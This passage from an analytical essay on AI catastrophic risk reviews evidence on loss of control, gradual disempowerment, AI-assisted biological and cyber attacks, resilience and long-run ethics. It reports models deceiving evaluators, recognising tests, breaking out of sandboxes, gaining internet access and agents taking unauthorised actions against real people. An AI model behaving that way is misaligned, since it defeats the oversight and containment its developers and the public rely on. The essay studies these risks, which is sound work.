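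Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. These include strategic deception, self-preservation, persuasion and a system's ability to copy itself without help. For each study, three reviewers judged whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues graded loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability.

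Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but the reviewers could not tell whether the systems were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns elicited by artificial prompts. Two studies of self-copying gave conflicting results. None of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. The selection probably favoured studies with striking positive results, which makes the lack of strong evidence more significant. But the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Researchers also cannot responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions.

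Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to neglect dangers with stronger evidence. They add that loss of control will tend to look less proven than an equally serious danger with simpler causes. The advice is sensible, but it leaves open how much weaker evidence a regulator should accept for a threat that might be irreversible.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company has since removed live internet access from this training and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A leading developer's containment had failed, which supports the worry about control, although gaining internet access is not by itself evidence of a plan to take power. But the company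 discovered the failure, stopped work and resumed eleven days later with stricter rules, which is the kind of correction that Aguirre expects to become impossible. The episode is a poor guide to a much more capable system, which might conceal its access or act before anyone gave the order to halt it.

Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Developers can evidently still produce a deceptive model without meaning to, as the argument about training predicts. However, a model may deceive people just to get a better score on its current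 task, which would not require a long-term goal. The tests also detected the problem, and OpenAI gave up a release because of them.

Tests like these may stop working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), published in December, describes alignment evaluations of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered the possibility that it was being tested by the institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In Anthropic's own tests, the model went beyond the limits of a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The improvement may be real, or the model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic rated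 the risk from the model as low, but acknowledged that such suspicion makes behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" based on older evidence. The UK result makes that rating look out of date, at least for the ability to recognise a test. A harmless model might also notice that a scenario looked artificial, so test awareness is weak evidence of hidden goals. It matters because a power-seeking model with the same ability could pass the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

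### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control to AI systems that follow instructions and never try to seize anything. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments could stop needing their citizens, and they extend this argument to the economy and culture, where competition could remove people from one role after another.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that once machines perform surgery more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will seem irresponsible. Relying on human managers, investors and officials will come to seem irresponsible too, even in a society that would prefer to keep people in charge. Countries that insisted on human decisions might fall behind others. Culture could change in a similar way as AI systems produced more of it and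 exchanged ideas directly with one another. The resulting norms might not serve human interests, and people who spent much of their day talking to AI would absorb them.

Duvenaud argues that people might struggle to defend their property even if they still owned the machines and collected the profits, because they would contribute nothing to an economy they no longer understood. He compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He expects life to be comfortable for most people at first, perhaps for a long time, and the danger to grow once the machine economy has expanded so far that land or energy becomes scarce. He admits that he has no decisive argument that people would lose everything, and that they might keep a small share indefinitely.

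Loyal AI advisers could warn people what was happening. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but points out that people have often seen a war coming and failed to prevent it. Governments might also restrict citizens' AI so that it couldn't help them organise against the state, while officials had fully loyal systems.

By that stage, gradual disempowerment is hard to distinguish from a human seizure of power. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence slowly until much of the army is automated and citizens have little connection to the state, and that a coup or other sudden takeover will follow. The slow loss of influence removes the obstacles that would stop a coup today.

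Even without a coup, it may be unclear who is in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it, and one group can keep control after another has lost it. In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the public has clearly lost control of national policy. The executives seem to have gained it, but they rely on their own AI systems to draft proposals and predict the results. If they could no longer judge that advice or manage without it, the human takeover would also be a loss of control. Uuk and colleagues left this passive loss of control out of their review, so their conclusion about the evidence does not cover it.

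The confusion could be dangerous in an emergency. Christiano imagines a government taking drastic action to shut down AI while ordinary people cannot tell whether the problem is the AI itself or officials and companies abusing it. Emergency powers to stop a dangerous system would look much like the start of a dictatorship, and citizens who resisted them for that reason could end up protecting the AI.

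## The view that biological and cyber attacks should come first

Unlike human takeover and AI takeover, biological and cyber attacks require neither AI more capable than today's nor armies and governments that have handed much of their work to AI. A system that helped an amateur make a virus would not have to outwit a government, and software that broke into a hospital's computers would not need goals of its own. The victims would be people alive now. Buyers can also test a vaccine or a software fix before they rely on it, but nobody can yet test a safeguard against superintelligence on a superintelligence.

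Amodei worries more about seizures of power than about terrorism, but his essays contain much of the case for treating biological and cyber attacks as more urgent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had already made the risk to computer security undeniable, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious trouble with AI acting on its own might not be far behind.

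### Ability and motive

Killing many people takes both the ability and the wish to do it, and Amodei argues that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a steady temperament and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years during his bombing campaign, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. But neither man used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks that even people this skilled could not have made or obtained one.

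He fears that AI could work like technical support, helping an ordinary person fix each mistake over weeks or months. A disturbed loner would then have an expert's ability without an expert's reasons for restraint.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people have the skill to make a dangerous virus and one person in a million wants to kill on the scale such a virus could. If skill and desire were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.03. If Amodei is right about careers and temperament, the number would be lower. If AI gave the same skill to a billion people, the expected number would be 1,000.

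Most of those people might still never attempt an attack. Amodei calls this the best objection to his argument, and says he rarely hears it. A biological attack could infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at a chosen enemy. It offers little to people with military fantasies and would take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. Amodei replies that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, can be very patient, and that one person with a rare motive is enough. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over several years and millions of people.

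The objection has some force, because many kinds of violence are already easy but remain rare. But even if these deterrents stopped 99% of the 1,000 people in the example, ten would remain. The example's more doubtful assumption is that AI can give an amateur all the necessary skill.

### Trials with novices

In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models perhaps doubled or tripled a person's chance of success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. Two larger studies of models from about the same time appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

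Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems to solve at a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had answered four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so more skilful users might have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

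*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, which is harder than answering questions about it. The research group Active Site ran the trial. For eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

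Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

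Some people concluded that amateurs lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from experience, and that AI cannot supply it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, offers a different explanation, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, rather than 21%.

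Many of the others had received bad advice on a step that required only a computer, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can know how many of the misled participants would have failed anyway. The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models gave amateurs little help in a laboratory, but it is poor evidence about models more than a year newer.

More recent signs are mixed. In October 2026, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to warn against relying on amateurs' inexperience for protection. The same month, the head of Britain's security service MI5 warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that models tested by the UK AI Security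 Institute (AISI) had improved at biology questions but still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish.

Some striking achievements also look less impressive on inspection. In 2026 the journal *Science* published work in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a blogger with academic training on such viruses, compares the AI to a poetry model that has studied many copies of one famous poem and paraphrases it on request.

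### Cyber attacks have already begun

The evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from experiments, but criminals and states already use AI in cyber attacks. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyber attacks had occurred on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, and that he expected AI to become the main means of cyber attack.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. It solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack against a small company's weakly defended network, a task that would take human experts about 20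 hours. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

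Sceptics thought the alarm was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. This is fair evidence that hacking ability does not immediately lead to disaster, but the models kept improving.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong security and no way in left on purpose. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168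 of computing. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

A real company would have been harder to attack in some ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections. There was no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In other ways a real company would have been easier to attack, because real networks contain old software and careless users, which this one did not.

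Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in AI had changed every organisation's calculation of risk. Safeguards on commercial models may not contain the danger for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its restrictions. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will be free to download in the first half of 2027.

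Harm may not require an attacker. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with access to the live internet. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Why cyber attacks usually kill fewer people

A hacker can attack thousands of targets from another country, fail at most of them and try again the next day. Most hackers want money or secrets, so they have a steady reason to attack and little to gain from anyone's death. Deaths from cyber attacks tend to be indirect, as when a hospital loses its records or a city loses power in winter. Staff can often use paper or manual controls while engineers make repairs. In a biological attack, a contagious virus spreads from each victim to others, so the harm can keep growing after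 the attacker has stopped.

Defenders also have a better chance of keeping up with hackers. An AI system that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, and the company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain important software, and committed $100 million in usage credits to the effort.

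This advantage depends on organisations installing the repairs. Hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that is difficult to update, and attackers can study a repair to learn which flaw it fixes. Attackers may also soon have similar tools. Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's own warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". After the December test, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and repairing flaws within hours. Large software companies might manage that but many small hospitals could not, so defence may keep pace overall while the least protected organisations suffer more.

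Biological defence is slower, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to detect it, make vaccines and deliver them to huge numbers of people. Amodei therefore puts more weight on prevention. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers about biological weapons. On some models, these filters account for close to 5% of the total cost of answering users. He also supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI.

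AI may help defenders catch up. Cara's *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines* (2026) reports that a vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge passed its first human trial. The vaccine appeared safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses, though a trial of this kind cannot show that it prevents disease. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve defence deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

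Better air filters, protective equipment and early warning systems could help against many diseases, including natural ones. Some precautions would also reduce laboratory accidents, which GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes as frequent but usually less severe than deliberate misuse. Spending on biological defence could therefore save many lives even if no terrorist ever used AI to make a weapon. By contrast, much of the research on robot armies or superintelligence would be wasted if those technologies never arrived.

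### Extinction, mirror life and recovery

Davidson doubts that a biological attack would cause extinction, which seems reasonable for ordinary diseases. Such a disease would have to reach remote islands, ships at sea and people who had isolated themselves, and leave too few survivors to rebuild a population.

Mirror life is a possible exception. Many of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove, and all known life uses the same handedness for its proteins and DNA. In 2024, prominent scientists warned against creating organisms with the opposite handedness. Enzymes that break down ordinary living matter might be unable to digest mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked and, in Amodei's worst case, destroy all life on Earth. If the bacteria spread through soil and water, avoiding other people would give little protection.

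The scientists' report concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades", though how to make them and what they would do are both very uncertain. Amodei thinks AI far more capable than the models of January 2026 might shorten that time. An attack that killed thousands or millions might need AI only slightly better than today's, but one that threatened extinction might need AI almost as advanced as a coup would. This weakens the claim that biological attacks are a nearer danger than takeovers.

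A disaster could also destroy civilisation without killing everyone, though history gives some reason to expect recovery. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within about two hundred years. A disease that killed 90% of people today would leave about 800 million, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. The survivors would have books, tools and buildings that people lacked then.

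If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain. If the population then grew by 1% a year, more slowly than it did in the late twentieth century, it would return to eight billion in about 460 years. In the first section's example of a million-year future, losing all value for 460 years would be a loss of 46,000 units. A permanent 1% loss would be more than twenty times as large.

Recovery might be much slower than this. Unlike medieval villages, which grew their own food, modern cities depend on distant farms, fuel and electricity. Survivors might lose skills that no book fully explains, and earlier generations have already used up the most accessible coal and oil. Even if the population recovered, its freedoms might not, because frightened people might accept a harsh government that then refused to give up its emergency powers. In that case, the attack would cause its lasting damage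 through a seizure of power.

Cyber attacks are even less likely to cause a permanent loss on their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. It presents this weapon as a way for one country to dominate another without nuclear weapons, so the permanent effects would come from war or conquest. For the very long run, the best reason to prevent such attacks may be that they could help a dictator or a misaligned AI system take over.

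### Deaths that need no long-run argument

People who put attacks first can accept all of this and still hold their position. Preventing millions of deaths matters a great deal whether or not humanity has a million years ahead of it. Their case does not depend on predicting which values will survive, how long a dictator could rule or what future generations will want.

The invented attack in the first section had a 20% chance of happening and destroyed only 0.02% of expected future value. Suppose it would also kill ten million people, so the expected number of deaths is two million. A programme that cut the chance of the attack to 18% would prevent 200,000 expected deaths. If it cost $20 billion, each death prevented would cost $100,000. US government agencies routinely treat safety rules as worthwhile at more than $10 million per death prevented, so the programme would still be good value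 if it were fifty times less effective and cost $5 million per death prevented.

This argument justifies spending a lot on defence against attacks, which people worried about takeovers can also support. It does not by itself put attacks ahead of a seizure of power, because dictatorships also kill people in the present. Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens through executions, labour camps and famines, and they needed human soldiers and officials to do it. Someone who counted only deaths in the next thirty years could therefore still put coups first, but would have to believe that a murderous regime backed by AI was about as likely in that time as a major biological attack.

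## The view that resilience matters more than ranking

Ranking these threats relies on forecasts, such as how likely a coup is or how soon an amateur could make a virus. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make these forecasts well enough to guide policy. They would rather improve society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong, which they call resilience.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit that will study how institutions can adapt to AI. They think advanced AI will transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI itself. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers and want it to become central.

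Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies take AI's potential seriously but ignore the obstacles between an invention and its effects. They think some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, and so concentrate on slowing AI down, while other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform those institutions. For example, AI might discover drugs quickly while clinical trials still took years, so they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

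### How the view has changed since 2025

The position goes back to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compared AI to electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. They expected AI's effects to take decades too. They also expected people to stay in control, because organisations would trust AI with important decisions only after it had proved reliable on lesser ones. In slides presenting the argument, Narayanan said of catastrophic risks that there was work to do "but we're on track".

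By November 2026 Narayanan and his colleagues were less relaxed. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't think it has happened yet. When they gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Such results go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

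Two of the 2025 arguments have also weakened. The first is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption would stay slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. The second is that AI must first prove itself on lesser tasks. This assumes that AI will behave the same way later, which is harder to assume now that Claude Mythos 5.2 so often considers whether it is being tested.

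Narayanan and Kapoor have become more worried about cyber attacks as well. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI which finds software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they accept that AI might remove this advantage, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption may therefore delay job losses without delaying attacks. It would delay a coup that relied on robot soldiers, but the 2025 essay doesn't directly address that threat because it deliberately left out military AI.

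### Resilience against each threat

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to include both making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, and limiting the damage if harm occurs. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope and its capacity to adapt. In an epidemic, crowded housing would make a country more vulnerable, spare hospital beds would help it cope, and factories that could switch to making a new vaccine would help it adapt.

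Resilience against a seizure of power depends on people and institutions that can refuse to go along with it. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members, some of whom had climbed over fences to get in, voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours after the declaration. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. Many of the soldiers had been slow to carry out their orders, whereas robots would have carried them out without delay unless somebody had designed them to do otherwise.

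Divided command could replace some of that hesitation. No single official could order the whole force into the capital, and a court or parliament would have its own means of halting it. Davidson proposes a technical version, in which one company's AI operates a robot and another company's AI can switch it off. Judges would also need experts and AI advisers from outside the government or company on trial. Rulers may remain more dependent on people than the previous sections suggest. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy", and if they are right, some officials will still be able to refuse orders.

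Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for ways around these controls. If an attack succeeds anyway, early detection matters a great deal. If infections double every three days, a government that detects the outbreak 15 days sooner can start to act when there are 1/32 as many. Routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses could reveal an outbreak before hospitals noticed anything unusual.

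Computer security is the best precedent. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing repairs. Governments did not ban computers. Free tools have for years been able to find some kinds of flaw far faster than any person, and they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders have better access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline. Narayanan and Kapoor want to extend rewards for reporting flaws, and testing with AI, to schools, hospitals and small businesses. Since some attacks will get through, a hospital also needs copies of its records that an intruder can't reach, and staff who have practised working without computers.

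Many of these measures would also hinder a misaligned AI system, which would have to break into the same computers as a human hacker. People would still need a way to switch the system off. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause the market. An electricity company could keep staff who regularly practised running its grid without AI. Switching the system off at one company would do little if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

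### Vast stakes and ungrounded probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the method of multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, at least for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or an exact model for an AI catastrophe. Estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to reverse the ranking in the first section's invented example of a coup and a biological attack.

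Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that people with very different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence will arrive in time. If preparing to deflect the asteroid had taken seven years, waiting would have been risky, and controlling superintelligence may also take long preparation.

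The philosopher David Thorstad has developed the objection to vast stakes in most detail. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports his suggestion that reducing bias, privacy violations and job disruption may be more important than addressing speculative existential risks. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he criticises the argument that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make something a priority. Anyone can invent such a possibility, and one of his examples is a future dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. If a small made-up probability were enough, stopping Carol and any number of other imaginary tyrants would be among the most important tasks in the world. Thorstad asks for evidence that a claim is plausible before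 giving it a substantial probability.

A dictator who uses AI is far more plausible than Carol. Many people have seized power, and AI could remove an obstacle that stopped others. There is much less evidence that such a dictator's rule would last for thousands or millions of years. Thorstad's objection therefore only slightly weakens the case for preventing coups, but it considerably weakens the claim that their long-run effects outweigh everything else.

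The expected length of the future is just as uncertain. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a 20% risk of extinction in every century, close to what some researchers estimate for the present one. The expected number of further centuries that humanity completes is then

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

In the first section's example of a million-year future, a permanent 1% loss was five thousand times as large as the loss from a ten-year disaster. If the future lasted only about 400 years, the permanent loss would be about twice as large as the loss from the disaster.

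Thorstad applies this reasoning to an existing estimate for a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its original level. On the most favourable of three models, the programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century and assumes that the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. That is still cheap for the many governments that will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, but good global health programmes cost only about $100. On the least favourable model, the cost could reach $3.1 million.

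People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to value each reduction in that danger, unless they expect later centuries to be safer. The blog Practical Ethics points out this awkward result. Thorstad's calculations cover only extinction, but a similar point applies to a lasting dictatorship, because it would end if humanity did.

Many people who care about the very long run expect later centuries to be much safer. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that they don't need to be confident of this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity soon becomes safe and survives for a million years, and a 99% chance that it survives only 400 more years. The expected harm of a permanent 1% loss is then more than 10,000 units, about fifty times that of the ten-year disaster.

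Thorstad asks what justifies the 1%. The risk of extinction would have to fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, then stay that low for perhaps a million years. If the chance of this were one in 100,000, it would add only 10 units to the expected loss. Chappell, replying to Thorstad's post, says that such a low figure also needs defending, because it requires great confidence about technology centuries from now. This seems right, and it leaves the two sides without an agreed probability to use in the calculation, even though the result depends heavily on it.

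Ignoring small probabilities would not solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which looks like an excellent deal. Suppose each later exchange also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 7,000 exchanges, the person has less than a 0.1% chance of getting any extra life. But anyone who stops earlier has to refuse ten times the reward because of a slightly higher risk.

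Most estimates for the threats compared here are not that small. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Cyclists sensibly wear helmets against smaller risks. Thorstad replies that the figure shrinks once it also reflects doubts about whether the future will be long and about the moral theory behind the calculation. For an AI-enabled coup in the next few decades, though, the main difficulty is that any estimate, whether 2% or 0.02%, rests on very little evidence.

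### Whether resilience would be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose tight limits on who can have powerful AI, partly because such limits would concentrate power. They also argue that freely available models would catch up within a few months, so governments should invest in resilience instead. But some defences take longer than that to build. A hospital, for example, can't replace its computers in a few months. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society can no longer reliably absorb new technologies, and that destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the US federal government as poor at the patient work that resilience requires, such as passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies. During an intelligence explosion that lasted months, only defences already in place would help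 much. Slowing AI down would therefore help their programme more than they suggest, and Kapoor and colleagues do accept that slower change can provide valuable time.

Resilience measures also have to compete for money. Those that Narayanan and Kapoor think would help in any future include early warning systems, AI experts in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. Secure computers would help against several threats at once, but stockpiled masks and independent courts address different threats, so somebody has to decide which to pay for first. Narayanan and Kapoor set priorities too. In their 2025 essay, they say that if AI is a normal technology, dangers such as concentrated power, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy are far more important than catastrophic ones. Because they decline to put numbers on the threats, their ranking is harder for others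 to check.

Takeovers are the hardest case for resilience, because recovery depends on institutions that a successful takeover would remove or control. After a cyber attack, engineers can restore the power and voters can punish a government that failed to prepare. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to compare the arguments that guests on a popular podcast made about AI's dangers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expected countermeasures to follow each advance, as they have in the past. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, argued that people can recover from mistakes in cyber security but get no second chance with an existential risk. The paper found that disputes of this kind come mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, so evidence might narrow them. If Yampolskiy is right, courts, divided command and off switches have to stop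 a takeover before it succeeds, because nobody would be free to use them afterwards.

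## Whether AI could make a seizure of power permanent

People have usually had another chance to change their government eventually, even under rulers who crushed every institution that could resist them. Dictators died, generals turned on them, crowds drove them out and foreign armies invaded. Over longer periods, new technologies and changing values undermined whole systems of government. Some researchers think AI could stop all of these from ending a regime, which would make a seizure of power permanent. Much of the disagreement about which threat should come first is about whether they are right.

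### How autocracies have ended

A dictatorship can outlast its dictator. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and kept the same basic rules. The Iranian revolution of 1979 replaced the Shah's monarchy with an autocracy run by clerics. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) treats Egypt as a change of leader and Iran as a change of regime, because in Iran a different group could now hold power. The study covers the 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone removed them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

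Monarchies were the most durable, with about 2% collapsing each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. Even at a steady 2% a year, a regime would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting 1,000 years. Ord roughly counts an effect as persistent if it lasts at least a tenth of humanity's future, which is 100,000 years in the first section's million-year example. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need an annual risk of collapse of about 1 in 144,000, nearly 3,000 times lower than the monarchies had, so making dictatorships somewhat more durable would not be enough.

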